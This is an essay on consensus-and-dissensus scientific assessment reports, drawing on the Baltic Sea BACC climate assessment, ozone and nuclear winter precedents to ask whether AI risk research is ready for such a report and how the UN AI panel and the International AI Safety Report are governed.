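# Consensus-and-dissensus reports on AI risk: how to separate established findings from contested ones

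## What a consensus-and-dissensus report is

A consensus-and-dissensus report assesses the published research on a subject. It sets out what scientists agree on, where competent studies contradict each other, and which questions have been studied too little for anyone to agree or disagree about. It does not recommend policies. The form comes from regional climate science. *Assessments of regional climate change and its impacts in Northern Europe* (Omstedt, von Storch and colleagues, 2015) traces it to a 2008 book, the BALTEX Assessment of Climate Change for the Baltic Sea Basin (BACC), which had a second edition in 2015.

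A finding is a single statement in such a report, with its grade and its sources. There is consensus on a finding when the competent studies of the question support the same answer. Dissensus is a documented disagreement between competent studies or experts that the evidence does not yet settle. A knowledge gap is a question with too little research for either agreement or disagreement. Dissensus and knowledge gaps are easy to confuse, as the Baltic authors sometimes did.

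### How the Baltic Sea assessment came about

BALTEX, the Baltic Sea Experiment, was a research network whose scientists worked only on the region's water and energy budgets from 1993 to 2002. A second phase added climate change, along with regional assessments for decision makers, according to GEWEX (2012), the international research programme on energy and water cycles.

By then the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had firmly established human-caused warming for the globe as a whole, but it was much less clear for a single region. Von Storch and Omstedt explain in *Introduction and Summary*, the opening chapter of the first edition, that weather noise grows as the area shrinks, until a systematic change becomes difficult or even impossible to detect. Research on the Baltic climate was also scattered across publications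 that non-scientists mostly could not use, according to *Climate Change in the Baltic Sea region*.

Hans von Storch, a climate researcher and mathematician, started the assessment (Baltic Earth, *BACC II*). He coordinated it from the GKSS research centre in Geesthacht, Germany, where he headed the Institute for Coastal Research (Helmholtz-Zentrum Geesthacht, *Climate change in the Baltic Sea basin*). The contributors were volunteers, most of them from countries around the Baltic. Dippner, Graham and colleagues (2006), in *BALTEX Assessment of Climate Change for the Baltic Sea Basin*, count more than 80 scientists from 12 countries, while Reckermann, Isemer and von Storch, in *Climate Change Assessment for the Baltic Sea Basin*, count 84 from 13. The contributors stopped adding new literature in 2006, and Springer published the book in January 2008.

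The second edition came out in May 2015 and covers research up to about 2012. *Rationale and process of the assessment of knowledge about regional climate change* (von Storch, 2018) puts the number of contributing authors at 141. Another count, of more than 180, includes the reviewers and the steering committee. The new edition added chapters on the climate since the last ice age and on the separate effects of aerosols (fine particles in the air) and land use.

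No country took part officially, according to *The Baltic Earth Assessment Reports*. Von Storch names this as a main difference from the IPCC, where government delegates approve the summaries. Scientists alone were responsible for the content, but the main user was HELCOM, the intergovernmental commission that protects the Baltic marine environment. HELCOM needed a climate assessment and contacted the BACC team when the work was already well under way. It then helped organise the conference in Göteborg in May 2006 where the team presented its results. Hans-Jörg Isemer, who wrote the preface to the summaries by Dippner and colleagues, called BACC a joint venture of BALTEX and HELCOM.

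BACC covered only the science, and HELCOM took BACC's findings into its political negotiations. In March 2007, before the book was published, representatives of the coastal countries adopted a HELCOM report that summarised them. Von Storch has defended this division of labour ever since. His German essay *Klimapolitik ist keine einfache moralische Entscheidung zwischen Gut und Böse* ("Climate policy is no simple moral decision between good and evil") argues that researchers describe connections, probabilities and consequences, and that these lead to demands only when somebody combines them with political goals and values.

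### The working rules

BACC could use only published, scientifically legitimate literature, which included conference proceedings and research institutes' reports as well as peer-reviewed papers. The first edition also had to cover, as far as possible, work in the region's many languages and not just in English.

The defining rule of a consensus-and-dissensus report is that its authors must take into account any study of good scientific and technical standard, even when nobody can reconcile its results with the majority view. Where the literature yields no consensus, they must say so plainly and document the differing views. Omstedt and colleagues call this "consensus on dissensus". A chapter's authors need not agree on the answer to a question, but they must agree that a disagreement exists and on a fair description of it.

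One weakness is that the published principles contain no test for whether a dissenting study is good enough to keep. The lead authors decide, and anonymous outside reviewers check their decisions. A lead author with strong views could in principle dismiss inconvenient work as poor if the reviewers didn't notice.

Further rules protect the authors' independence. They may not accept money or influence from groups with a political, economic or ideological agenda, though such groups are welcome to send in questions. According to Omstedt and colleagues, the process had no external funding, but it relied on GKSS, which housed the BALTEX secretariat, and on the time of many salaried scientists. Assessors also step down once a report is complete, to make room for others. For the second edition, all the lead authors were new, although some of their predecessors moved to the steering committee. After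 publication, Baltic Earth, the network that succeeded BALTEX in 2013, opened a public page for corrections. An early entry dealt with a temperature given for the Medieval Warm Period.

Other teams soon copied the format. A report on the Hamburg region appeared in 2010, with a second edition in 2017. The city government helped decide its format and questions, but the scientists alone were responsible for the answers. A report on the North Sea, known as NOSCCA, followed in 2016. It had 32 lead authors and 95 co-authors, and its political counterpart was OSPAR, the commission for the north-east Atlantic. In early 2021 Baltic Earth was preparing a third Baltic assessment. These reports show that the format works in more than one place, but they are weak evidence on whether it works in another field, because all of them deal with climate in northern Europe and von Storch co-chaired both the Hamburg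 and the Baltic reports.

### An agreed finding, a contested one and a gap

Air temperature is a good example of agreement. The second edition reports "a clear increase in surface air temperature in the Baltic Sea basin" over the observational record, which begins in 1871. It gives the average warming up to 2011 as 0.11 °C a decade north of the 60th parallel and 0.08 °C south of it, though the winter trend in the north is not statistically significant.

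The same authors write that "the magnitude of future sea-level rise is highly contested in the scientific community" and that researchers may need several years to reconcile the estimates. They explain that experts disagree about how much confidence each modelling approach deserves, and that the data for estimating what Greenland and Antarctica will contribute do not go back far enough. They still offer a working figure, a rise of 0.7 m by the end of the century, give or take 0.3 m, under one scenario of future emissions. They label it as one projection among many and set it beside the IPCC's range of 0.26 to 0.82 m. The upper end of the Baltic figure, 1.0 m, exceeds that range. A harbour engineer who reads this gets a number to plan with and knows how uncertain it is.

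The effect of aerosols and changing land use on the regional climate is an example of a knowledge gap. The authors found literature on the mechanisms but virtually nothing that quantified the effect, so there was no dispute to document.

The line between a dispute and a knowledge gap is not always this clear. The authors call a possible future decline in river run-off "contested" because few simulations exist, which on the definitions above makes it at least partly a knowledge gap. Von Storch's slide on global climate change lists matters such as the speed of sea-level rise under "Dissensus" but describes them as "uncertain", and researchers can agree completely that a number is uncertain. Telling gaps from disputes matters in practice because a gap calls for new studies, while a dispute calls for somebody to work out why the existing studies differ.

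Two more terms come from climate research. Detection means showing that a change is larger than ordinary variation would produce. Attribution means showing which cause produced a detected change, and how much of it. A trend can be real without having been detected in this sense. In 2006 Dippner and colleagues reported that the Baltic region had warmed by more than 0.7 °C in a century and that the trend was statistically significant, yet nobody had shown that it was larger than natural variability could produce. Von Storch and Omstedt wrote in the first edition that no rigorous detection studies existed for the Baltic basin, and that their assessment had prompted some. By 2015 the first such studies had found some evidence of a human signal in temperature, but attribution was still weak. Trends in sea-surface temperature, which had earlier been contested, were by then agreed on.

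Confidence is a grade, expressed in words, of how far readers can rely on a finding, based on the evidence and agreement behind it. The second edition restates the main results of the first, describing continued warming during this century as "almost certain" and a partly human cause of the warming so far as only "plausible". A reader who knows nothing about climate models can tell from those words which claim was better supported.

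### Surveys, open letters and unanimous reports

The expert survey is one of several other kinds of document that claim to convey what experts think. The Baltic scientists produced one too. In 2010 Dennis Bray and colleagues asked the region's climate researchers for their views. A clear majority agreed that the climate was changing, but respondents were less certain about the causes. A survey like this shows what researchers believe, but not which studies led them to believe it.

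The same goes for surveys on AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, on criteria including probability and severity. Surveys have the advantage that experts can rate matters that hardly anyone has researched. However, readers cannot trace a rating back to its evidence, as they can with a finding that cites its sources.

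An open letter is further from the research. Its signatories endorse a single text, usually a demand, and its persuasive force depends on how many people sign and their standing. Someone who accepts only half of the text can only sign or decline, and either way the letter doesn't record which half they reject.

The most similar kind of report prints only what all its authors accept, and is easy to mistake for a consensus-and-dissensus report. If one author in twelve cannot accept a sentence, a consensus-and-dissensus report prints the disagreement, while a unanimous report drops the sentence or softens it until the twelfth author gives in. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues complained in 2007 that the IPCC's search for consensus on future sea-level rise had drawn attention away from a full exploration of the uncertainties. BACC covered the same subject a few years later and printed the dispute.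 A statement that every author accepts is hard to dismiss, but a reader of a unanimous report cannot tell whether a missing topic was unimportant, unstudied or fiercely disputed.

### The question for AI

United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* describes a scientific panel on AI that the United Nations launched in 2025. Like the IPCC, the panel is meant to inform governments without directly prescribing policy. AI researchers may not agree on enough to fill such a report. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), an appeal to one of the field's large research conferences, concedes that there is "immense disagreement" among the experts. Some expect AI to displace human labour entirely by 2027, while others regard it as a very important but normal technology.

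The paper still favors trying to reach consensus. It argues that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached consensus only through sustained effort. It adds that experts can agree on some points without settling their main dispute. For example, experts who differ on how dangerous it is to release AI models openly can still agree to evaluate the "marginal" risk, meaning the danger that openness adds to what already exists.

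The Baltic precedent gives this argument only limited support. *BALTEX assessment of climate change for the Baltic Sea basin (BACC)* reports consensus on almost everything and dissensus only in minor aspects. Climate researchers had well over a century of temperature readings for the region, and according to von Storch, the basic questions about human influence on climate had been answered in outline since the 1990s. AI experts disagree about the main questions, and the systems they study change from month to month.

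The kinds of evidence are also very unequal. Noetel describes AI risks as ranging from familiar present-day harms to unprecedented and potentially catastrophic ones. Fraud with cloned voices already has victims, so researchers can count them and compare studies, much as BACC did with ice winters. A permanent loss of human control over AI systems has not occurred, so the evidence consists of arguments, laboratory tests and forecasts. Can one report cover both and word each finding so that readers know which kind of evidence supports it?

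## When a field is ready for such a report

Before a team can write such a report on AI, it has to find out whether researchers know enough to fill one. In his German essay on climate policy, von Storch describes how climate physics reached that point. Researchers first had to obtain reliable data on how the atmosphere and oceans had changed. They also had to distinguish natural fluctuations from those caused by people, and they needed models that combined the atmosphere, oceans, ice, land and carbon cycle well enough to support plausible statements about the future. He regards these basic questions as answered, in outline, since the 1990s.

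Von Storch gives much of the credit for the second task to Klaus Hasselmann, who later won the Nobel Prize in physics. Hasselmann's concept of detection and attribution showed that natural variability inside the climate system could not alone explain the observed changes, and that greenhouse gases had to be part of the explanation. Von Storch worked in Hasselmann's group and helped to find the human signal, so he is describing his own group's success. He says that regional statements, small-scale processes and tipping points all still need more work.

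As an entry requirement this would be too strict. The IPCC dates from 1988, and its first assessment, in 1990, judged that unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect was unlikely for a decade or more. The best-known assessment in science therefore began before researchers had separated human from natural change. Von Storch's account also leaves out some things that climate researchers could mostly take for granted, such as an object of study that holds still for a few years. A test for AI has to include them:

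1. People have observed manifestations, meaning effects in the world and not only in tests or forecasts.
2. Some evidence attributes those effects to AI.
3. The published literature does not depend on interested parties.
4. Researchers use the same measures.
5. The thing they study changes more slowly than the authors write.
6. The experts accept common rules of evidence.

This is a working test, not an established standard, and the cases below show where it needs loosening.

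### What each condition contributes

Manifestations give researchers something to count. If two studies disagree about how long the Baltic froze in a given winter, somebody can check the records. No such records exist for whether AI systems will one day escape human control, so researchers who disagree about it can hold their positions indefinitely. A field without manifestations can still produce a large literature, but many of its disputes will be about assumptions.

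Attribution matters because several causes often act at once. Dippner and colleagues found the Baltic's marine ecosystem particularly hard to assess because fishing, pollutants and excess nutrients were changing it at the same time as the climate. If a report on AI listed trends such as more fraud or fewer jobs for beginners without attribution, readers wouldn't know whether AI had contributed to them. The second Baltic edition points out that attribution studies are also biased, because researchers prefer to study records that look interesting and journals are more likely to publish positive results.

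An independent literature lets outsiders check what they read. AI researchers would find it hard to copy BACC's ban on money and influence from interested groups. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who wrote *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, admits that the conference is entangled with the AI industry. Many company staff attend, and the industry is represented in the conference's leadership and provides much of its funding. He thinks the organisers can manage this as they already manage conflicts of interest in peer review.

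That may work for a single paper, where an editor can pick a different reviewer, but it doesn't help when only one company has the data. Bommasani notes that there is still very little evidence on what people use large AI models for, although NeurIPS received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025. If five papers analyse the same company's usage figures, their agreement counts as only one observation. Excluding all company reports would be worse, because it would discard a lot of evidence. A more workable condition is that someone without a stake must be able to check the result.

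Shared measures let researchers tell whether two studies disagree. Even climate researchers have trouble with this. BALTEX (2012), in a summary of the second edition's draft results, complained that some scientists did not take homogeneity seriously enough. A series of measurements is homogeneous if it stays comparable over time, which it doesn't if somebody moves the thermometer halfway through. The problem is much bigger in AI. The European Union's AI Act requires the developers of certain powerful models to evaluate them with tools "reflecting the state of the art", but Bommasani points out that scientists have not agreed on what the state of the art is. If one laboratory finds a model dangerous on its own test and another finds it harmless on a different test, they may both be right.

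The field must also change slowly compared with the time the report takes to write. Work on the second edition of the Baltic assessment began in April 2010, five years before it was published. At the long-term rate, the northern part of the basin warmed by roughly 0.05 °C in that time, so the temperature chapter didn't have to be rewritten. An AI report on the same schedule would describe systems that few people still used. Authors can partly address this by dating their findings. A finding about how fraudsters used cloned voices in 2025 will still be true in 2030, but authors can't use it to describe the systems of 2030.

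Experts who accept common rules of evidence can disagree about an answer and still agree on what would count for or against it. A small example comes from September 2012, when the Baltic authors presented their drafts to about 110 people in Tallinn. Their summary described climate change as a serious issue but, in many cases, questionable as the dominant one. Mikko Alestalo, who commented on the BACC (2012) blog, replied that this sounded more like an opinion and asked whether anyone had compared the issues scientifically. The published key findings state instead that, in many cases, researchers still need to evaluate the relative importance of the various drivers. Both sides of the exchange could have accepted this statement of a knowledge gap.

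Such an exchange makes no progress without common rules for evidence. If one group of AI researchers accepts laboratory demonstrations as evidence of a danger and another accepts only harm outside the laboratory, each can dismiss the other's evidence. Public health avoids much of this problem by using GRADE, a common system for rating evidence.

### BACC went ahead without regional attribution

The first Baltic assessment did not meet the attribution condition, since no study had yet separated the region's warming from natural variability. Other researchers had already tied the hemisphere's warming to greenhouse gases, and Dippner and colleagues saw that the Baltic trends were consistent with climate model projections for the region. They called a partly human cause plausible on that basis.

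By the Tallinn conference, the situation had improved somewhat. According to BALTEX, natural factors alone could no longer explain the temperature changes of the last few decades, but researchers understood the other drivers too poorly for formal attribution studies. Observed precipitation also did not follow the model scenarios. Alestalo, again on the BACC blog, wanted the authors to reconsider how they described the limits of regional attribution, because there should be no uncertainty about the claim at the global level. His concern was reasonable, since readers can easily mistake a weak regional finding for doubt about a strong global one.

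The early attribution studies also partly disagreed. Barkhordarian (2016) recalls that Bhend and von Storch found in 2009 that the observed warming was consistent with simulated human influence. That same year, van Oldenborgh and colleagues found that global models significantly underestimated the spring warming, mainly because they misrepresented atmospheric circulation and snow cover. Later work strengthened the case for a human cause. In *An Attempt to Deconstruct the Observed Climate Trends in the Baltic Sea*, Barkhordarian and Mechoso estimated natural variability from a 2,000-year simulation of past climate and found that the recent change exceeded it. When Christensen, Dierschke and colleagues updated the assessment in 2022, the main conclusions of both earlier editions still held. The update came from the same network as the earlier editions, so it wasn't an outside check, but starting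 early does not seem to have harmed the temperature findings.

The treatment of salinity was less successful. The 2006 summaries found no long-term trend in the Baltic's salinity during the 20th century, but expected it to tend to fall and projected a decrease of 8 to 50%. They warned that these figures came from only four regional simulations. Six years later BALTEX called the decline "a frequent misunderstanding" of the first edition and said that edition had made no such statement. This is hard to reconcile with what Dippner and colleagues wrote in 2006.

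In the discussion after Tallinn, Anders Omstedt, one of the editors of the 2006 summaries, explained that climate models had large errors in the region's water balance and that historical evidence suggested a warmer climate there was a drier one. He proposed writing instead that the sea "may become fresher or saltier", depending on the net inflow of fresh water. The 2015 book left the direction of change open.

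Neither the explanation for the warming nor the salinity projection was based on direct observation in the region. The warming finding lasted because other researchers had tested its mechanism on a larger scale. The models behind the salinity projection could not reproduce even the present water balance.

This limits how much encouragement AI researchers can take from BACC. AI has no global attribution study that a national or sectoral report could borrow from. The nearest substitute is a controlled experiment, but readers would have to accept that people behave much the same way outside the experiment as they do in it.

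### Ozone before the hole

Chemists were worried about the ozone layer before anyone had seen serious damage to it. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy many ozone molecules. The US National Academy of Sciences published an assessment of the danger in 1976. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin did not report the hole over Antarctica until May 1985.

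The early assessors worked before the ozone hole was discovered, but they could examine most steps of the mechanism separately. Laboratories could measure how fast the reactions ran, and instruments could detect CFCs in the air and chlorine compounds in the stratosphere. The assessors still had to calculate how much ozone would disappear.

The basic claim held up, but none of the models predicted the most important event, which was that most of the damage first appeared over Antarctica in spring. They projected gradual thinning and missed this because they left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles in the polar stratosphere. A tested mechanism was enough to establish that CFCs threatened the ozone layer, but researchers needed observations to learn where and how fast the ozone would thin.

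Ozone was also an unusually easy problem. An essay in Asterisk magazine points out that CFCs were trace compounds, produced in fairly small volumes and often easy to replace. It cites the social scientists Steve Rayner and Gwyn Prins, who complained in 2007 that the designers of the Kyoto climate treaty had borrowed too quickly from agreements on ozone, sulphur and nuclear weapons. They were writing about treaties, but borrowing the format of a climate assessment for AI carries a similar risk. Chlorine reacts with ozone the same way everywhere, whereas the harm from an AI system depends on who uses it and how other people respond.

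### Nuclear winter, which has never happened

A nuclear winter is a collapse in temperatures after a nuclear war. Soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere and block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what nuclear weapons do to a city, but it remains unclear whether the attacks had any global environmental effect. Even so, the international Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE) published a two-volume assessment in the 1980s. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviewed the subject again at the request of the US Congress.

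The committee split the chain of causes into six stages: the way the weapons are used, the fires, the rise and spread of the smoke, the response of the climate, the damage to ecosystems and the effects on society. For each stage, the members set out findings, uncertainties and missing data. They ran no models of their own and did not connect any particular war to a particular outcome. Where they had no observations, they used wildfires, volcanic eruptions and famines as stand-ins, which they called inherently imperfect. They also warned that overall uncertainty always grows along the chain, however well researchers understand any one stage.

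Researchers have tested some stages much better than others. The atmospheric physics is fairly firm. Air in the stratosphere mixes very little vertically, so soot that gets there can stay for years. The amount of soot that would get there is less certain. The National Academies committee found that researchers know far less about what there is to burn in cities than in the countryside. Historical city fires may be poor guides because building materials and safety standards have changed. Nobody knows how well firefighters could work after a nuclear attack.

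Nuclear winter has never occurred, but the scenarios researchers study have changed since the 1980s. Many earlier studies assumed exchanges of tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than today's stockpiles would allow. Some assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, but the committee thought it more likely to fire about half. The committee's own four scenarios range from 2,000 warheads down to one. A finding about nuclear winter therefore needs a date and an assumed arsenal, much as a finding about AI needs a date and a named system.

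The study would also have had trouble with BACC's rules on independence. Congress commissioned it through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's warheads, and its first phase drew on classified information. The second phase was unclassified, so outsiders can check that part. AI assessors face a similar problem when the best evidence is held by AI companies.

Observation was not necessary for a useful report. Readers learn which links are strong and what research would strengthen the others. They do not learn how likely a given war is to cause a nuclear winter, and on this evidence the committee was right not to say.

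*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, likens AI to the uncertain and complex cascades of a nuclear winter and rejects the popular comparison with nuclear war itself. The nuclear winter comparison helps organise an assessment, because authors can go through the chain stage by stage. It also suggests that AI will be harder to assess than nuclear winter. The National Academies committee found that complex human behaviour dominates the beginning of the nuclear chain, where people make decisions in a war, and the end, where markets and societies react. The stages in between are mostly physics, chemistry and biology, whereas in many accounts of AI risk human decisions matter at every stage.

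### Whether the harm has to come first

Some people would, with good reason, refuse to write a report before there are manifestations. An assessment consolidates results, and without observations there may be little to consolidate except models that share the same assumptions. The ozone models agreed fairly well with each other about Antarctica but were wrong. A report's contents also gain credibility from its authors' standing. In the Tallinn discussion, Von Storch objected to people who use the "authority of science" for personal agendas, and a book that looked like BACC but consisted mostly of conjecture would make that easy.

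An early report might play down the worst risks, as Oppenheimer and colleagues complained the IPCC had done. Bommasani explains that people agree most easily on numerical estimates of expected outcomes. In AI, he sees the most disagreement among experts over the extreme risks.

The case for publishing a report before a risk's effects are observed starts from the greenhouse effect. Svante Arrhenius modelled it in 1896, and Charles David Keeling began systematic measurements of carbon dioxide in the 1950s, long before anyone could detect human influence in the temperature record. A rule that assessors must wait for observed effects would have kept them silent for decades while evidence for the mechanism built up. When the harm is irreversible, the rule makes no sense, because a report published after the harm appears comes too late to be used.

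Requiring evidence of present harm can also distort research. The Asterisk essay argues that uncertainty about the future was always reason enough to cut emissions, and that climate advocates went wrong when they stopped relying on that argument. At a 2012 workshop in La Jolla, California, participants discussed how to show that climate change was already causing concrete damage, partly with lawsuits in mind. The essay blames this effort for exaggerated claims about individual weather disasters. It is hostile to climate activism, and many researchers who study such disasters would reject its account of their work, but the incentive it describes is real. If a report on AI counted only harm that had already happened, campaigners would have reason to present each new incident as proof of a much larger danger.

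The three cases suggest that going ahead is right, within limits. A mechanism can substitute for observed manifestations if researchers have tested its links separately, in conditions close to the real ones, and if the finding claims no more than the tests cover. The ozone chemistry and the physics behind Baltic warming met both conditions, but the salinity projection didn't. Even for ozone, no test of the known chemistry could have revealed the ozone hole, because the known chemistry didn't include the decisive reactions.

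For loss of control, this means authors can report what a system did in a test and under what instructions. They can't infer from this alone what systems will do once companies and governments depend on them, because nobody has tested whether one predicts the other.

### Whether AI researchers are too divided

Bommasani expects many of his colleagues to reject the idea, arguing that AI researchers disagree too much about fundamental issues. He points to the precedent of climate science and replies that people with opposed priorities often need the same tools. A researcher who worries about today's harms and one who worries about harms in the 2030s both benefit from better measurement.

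A conference can organise the sustained effort he credits for the climate consensus, but it can't supply the better data and methods that climate scientists acquired in the meantime.

The objection applies mainly to reports that need everyone to agree. A consensus-and-dissensus report can present a disagreement, provided both sides accept enough of the same evidence for someone to describe it fairly.

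The disagreement over which AI models a law should cover looks like ordinary dissensus. The Biden administration required developers to report safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Bommasani finds three positions on such thresholds in the literature. Some researchers support them if regulators design them well, others reject them because computing power is a poor proxy for risk, and a third group would use them only in combination with more direct measures. How large a burden the law should impose on companies is a political matter, but a report could set out the studies on each side of the empirical question of how well computing power predicts dangerous behaviour.

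Disputes about extreme risks may be of a different kind and may need to be handled differently. Bommasani suggests that NeurIPS stage debates on unsettled questions and survey researchers before and after the conference, which would help to show whether they do. If researchers change their opinions when they hear new evidence, they presumably share some idea of what counts as evidence. Unchanged opinions could mean that they don't, or only that the debate was bad.

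### One field, many findings

AI research as a whole doesn't meet the six conditions, but climate research wouldn't either, and the IPCC and BACC published reports without waiting for every subject to be ready. According to the Asterisk essay, the IPCC's latest assessment reports that scientists have detected more intense heat waves and heavier rain worldwide, but no comparable global change in hurricanes, droughts, floods or wildfires. BACC covered air temperature and acidification in the same book, although observations had not yet confirmed the acceleration in acidification that models indicated.

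Most of the conditions are better applied to each finding than to the field as a whole. Fraud with cloned voices has already happened, and a finding about past cases will not go out of date. Its weak point is attribution, because some of the victims might have lost their money to a fraudster with an ordinary voice. A finding about what a model did in a laboratory has a known cause, but it may depend on a measure that only one group uses or a model that only its developer can examine. Permanent loss of control has not happened, and at least one link in the mechanism behind the forecast is untested. One report can include all of these as long as its authors say which condition each one fails to meet.

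The whole author team has to share the same rules of evidence, because somebody must be able to compare a disputed finding with an agreed one and explain why they differ. If the authors can't agree on what makes a study good enough to include, they aren't ready to start, however much literature there is.

Judging finding by finding will tempt authors to fill the report with the subjects that pass, and readers may then conclude that whatever is missing is unimportant. The Baltic authors met a similar problem in attribution research, where the interesting records got most of the attention, and they called for routine statements on a list of variables and regions fixed in advance. AI report authors could likewise fix their list of questions before they search the literature and print an entry for each one, even if the entry is only a line about a gap. The second Baltic edition came close to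 this. It included chapters on the effects of climate change on cities, farming, forestry and coastal erosion for the first time, even though, according to BALTEX, little consensus had emerged on how these would develop or what part climate change played in them.

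## Who writes the report, who approves it and how often it appears

Even when authors share rules of evidence, somebody has to appoint them, and somebody has to decide whether a government or a company may change what they write. These choices affect the report's credibility (how far other scientists trust its findings) and its legitimacy (whether governments accept it as a fair basis for negotiation even when they dislike the findings). Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' article *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026), he says that heavy government involvement can damage credibility, but that policymakers may find the report irrelevant if scientists shut governments out completely. With AI, the authors also have to work quickly.

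The IPCC and BACC differ greatly in who writes their reports, who approves them and how often they appear. Two newer bodies have settled the same questions for AI. The British government commissioned what is now the International AI Safety Report at a summit in Bletchley Park in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) in February 2026 for three years.

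| | IPCC | BACC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions it | Member governments | The scientists' own research network | The British government, with other states' support | The UN General Assembly |
| Who picks the authors | A scientific bureau, mostly from governments' nominations | The network | The chair picks the writers; states nominate an advisory panel | The Secretary-General proposes members, the General Assembly appoints them |
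| Who reviews the draft | Thousands of experts, then governments | Anonymous outside scientists | The advisory panel and senior advisers | The members; wider consultation came after the first report |
| Who may change the text | Governments, line by line, in the summary | The authors | The chair | The panel |
| How it handles interests | Confidential declarations to a standing committee | No money from interested groups | Prints contributors' affiliations | Candidates must disclose; no published declarations as of July 2026 |
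| How often it appears | Every 5–7 years | 2008 and 2015, updated 2022 | About once a year | Once a year, plus short briefs |
| What it gains | Legitimacy | Credibility | Speed, and one person answerable for the text | Speed, and members from every region |
| What it loses | Speed, and some credibility if governments soften the text | Speed, and any formal claim on governments | Legitimacy with states that had little say | Credibility, until it publishes its procedures |

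### Commissioning the report and choosing its authors

Whoever commissions a report also decides what it leaves out. The General Assembly resolution that founded the UN panel, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), restricts the panel to non-military AI. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* that the British-led report covered only the risks of general-purpose systems. It therefore omitted recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already affect many people, and the benefits of AI, which many governments care about more than the risks.

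BACC's scientists could choose their own questions, and they were lucky that HELCOM wanted the answers. An AI network that commissions its own report would do better to find its main user before drafting starts. The user can then propose questions, as the city of Hamburg did, without influencing the answers.

The UN panel has the most elaborate selection process. The Secretary-General must hold an open call and consider the candidates that states nominate. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. According to the Inquirer, António Guterres said he chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies had reviewed them. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, but the two countries together hold only four seats. The panel therefore has a better claim to speak to countries that buy AI than a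 committee of the field's most cited researchers would.

In February 2026 the United States declined to back the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, although it had supported the project's launch at Bletchley Park. That month it also demanded a recorded vote on the members of a UN panel set up to assess AI. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine abstained because it suspected the Russian nominee of a conflict of interest, citing his links to a state-owned bank.

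Neither refusal stopped a report from appearing. Bengio didn't need American approval for his text, and the General Assembly could appoint the panel by majority vote. In the IPCC, where governments must agree on the summary, a single determined delegation can delay it. But such refusals may do serious damage in the long run. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts the American share of computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at 75%. If the government best placed to obtain the developers' evidence ignores an assessment, the authors lose a reader and a possible source of that evidence.

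### Who may change the text

Representatives of 195 governments go through the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, while scientists keep responsibility for the underlying chapters. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues explain in *Potential futures for the IPCC’s approach to artificial intelligence* that, as a result, diplomats usually don't dispute the summary when they later negotiate climate policy. There is no such assurance for BACC or the two AI reports. The drawback of the IPCC process is the time and labour it takes. The sixth assessment lasted from 2015 to 2023 and occupied more than 700 selected authors, and the seventh will end in 2029 or 2030.

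Government approval may also weaken the findings. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks of advanced AI. The participants saw the appeal of a body like the IPCC that would compare independently built risk models. But they noted that the IPCC's search for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments with an interest in "conservative" estimates, meaning low ones. Jackson and colleagues expect similar pressure in AI, because developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to present the risks of their systems as small.

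This warning comes from a workshop. Jackson and colleagues don't compare drafts with approved texts, so their paper doesn't show how much governments changed the drafts. Still, the warning fits Oppenheimer's complaint about the IPCC and sea-level rise, and the paper's account of the developers' incentives is hard to dispute.

There is also pressure in the other direction. Ireland's representative on the advisory panel published a short dissent from the 2024 interim edition of the British-led report, calling its general tone "excessively negative". Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complain that the UN panel emphasised catastrophic risk and covered the harms of existing systems in less depth. They think this reflects the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. Researchers who have spent ten years studying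 a danger are unlikely to rate it as minor, even if they have no financial incentive to call it serious.

The Irish dissent is a good model for involving governments in a consensus-and-dissensus report. Ireland couldn't remove a sentence, but readers could see who objected and to what. If a commissioner insists on government approval anyway, the authors should at least publish the version they submitted alongside the approved version.

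The UN panel controls its own text, but outsiders can't see how it settles disagreements. Its report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Some members probably reject parts of the report, but readers can't tell which parts or why. Tucker and colleagues note that the panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement. The founding resolution contains no procedure for doing so, and after the vote in February the British delegate asked the members to agree on a procedure and publish it.

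### One report or two

In August 2024, before the UN panel existed, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School's AI governance group proposed splitting the job between organisations. Pouget and colleagues, who wrote the proposal after a workshop in July, argue that no single organisation can produce a report that is fast, technically deep, broad in scope and acceptable to every government. Each extra topic and each extra delegation slows the work.

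One proposal was to produce two separate reports. The UN and its member states would write a broad report on AI's benefits and risks, following the IPCC's model, over a cycle of several years. Independent academics would write a report on advanced AI every year, and governments would do little more than endorse its list of questions. The UN could formally request the annual report as material for its own, but each could be published on its own schedule.

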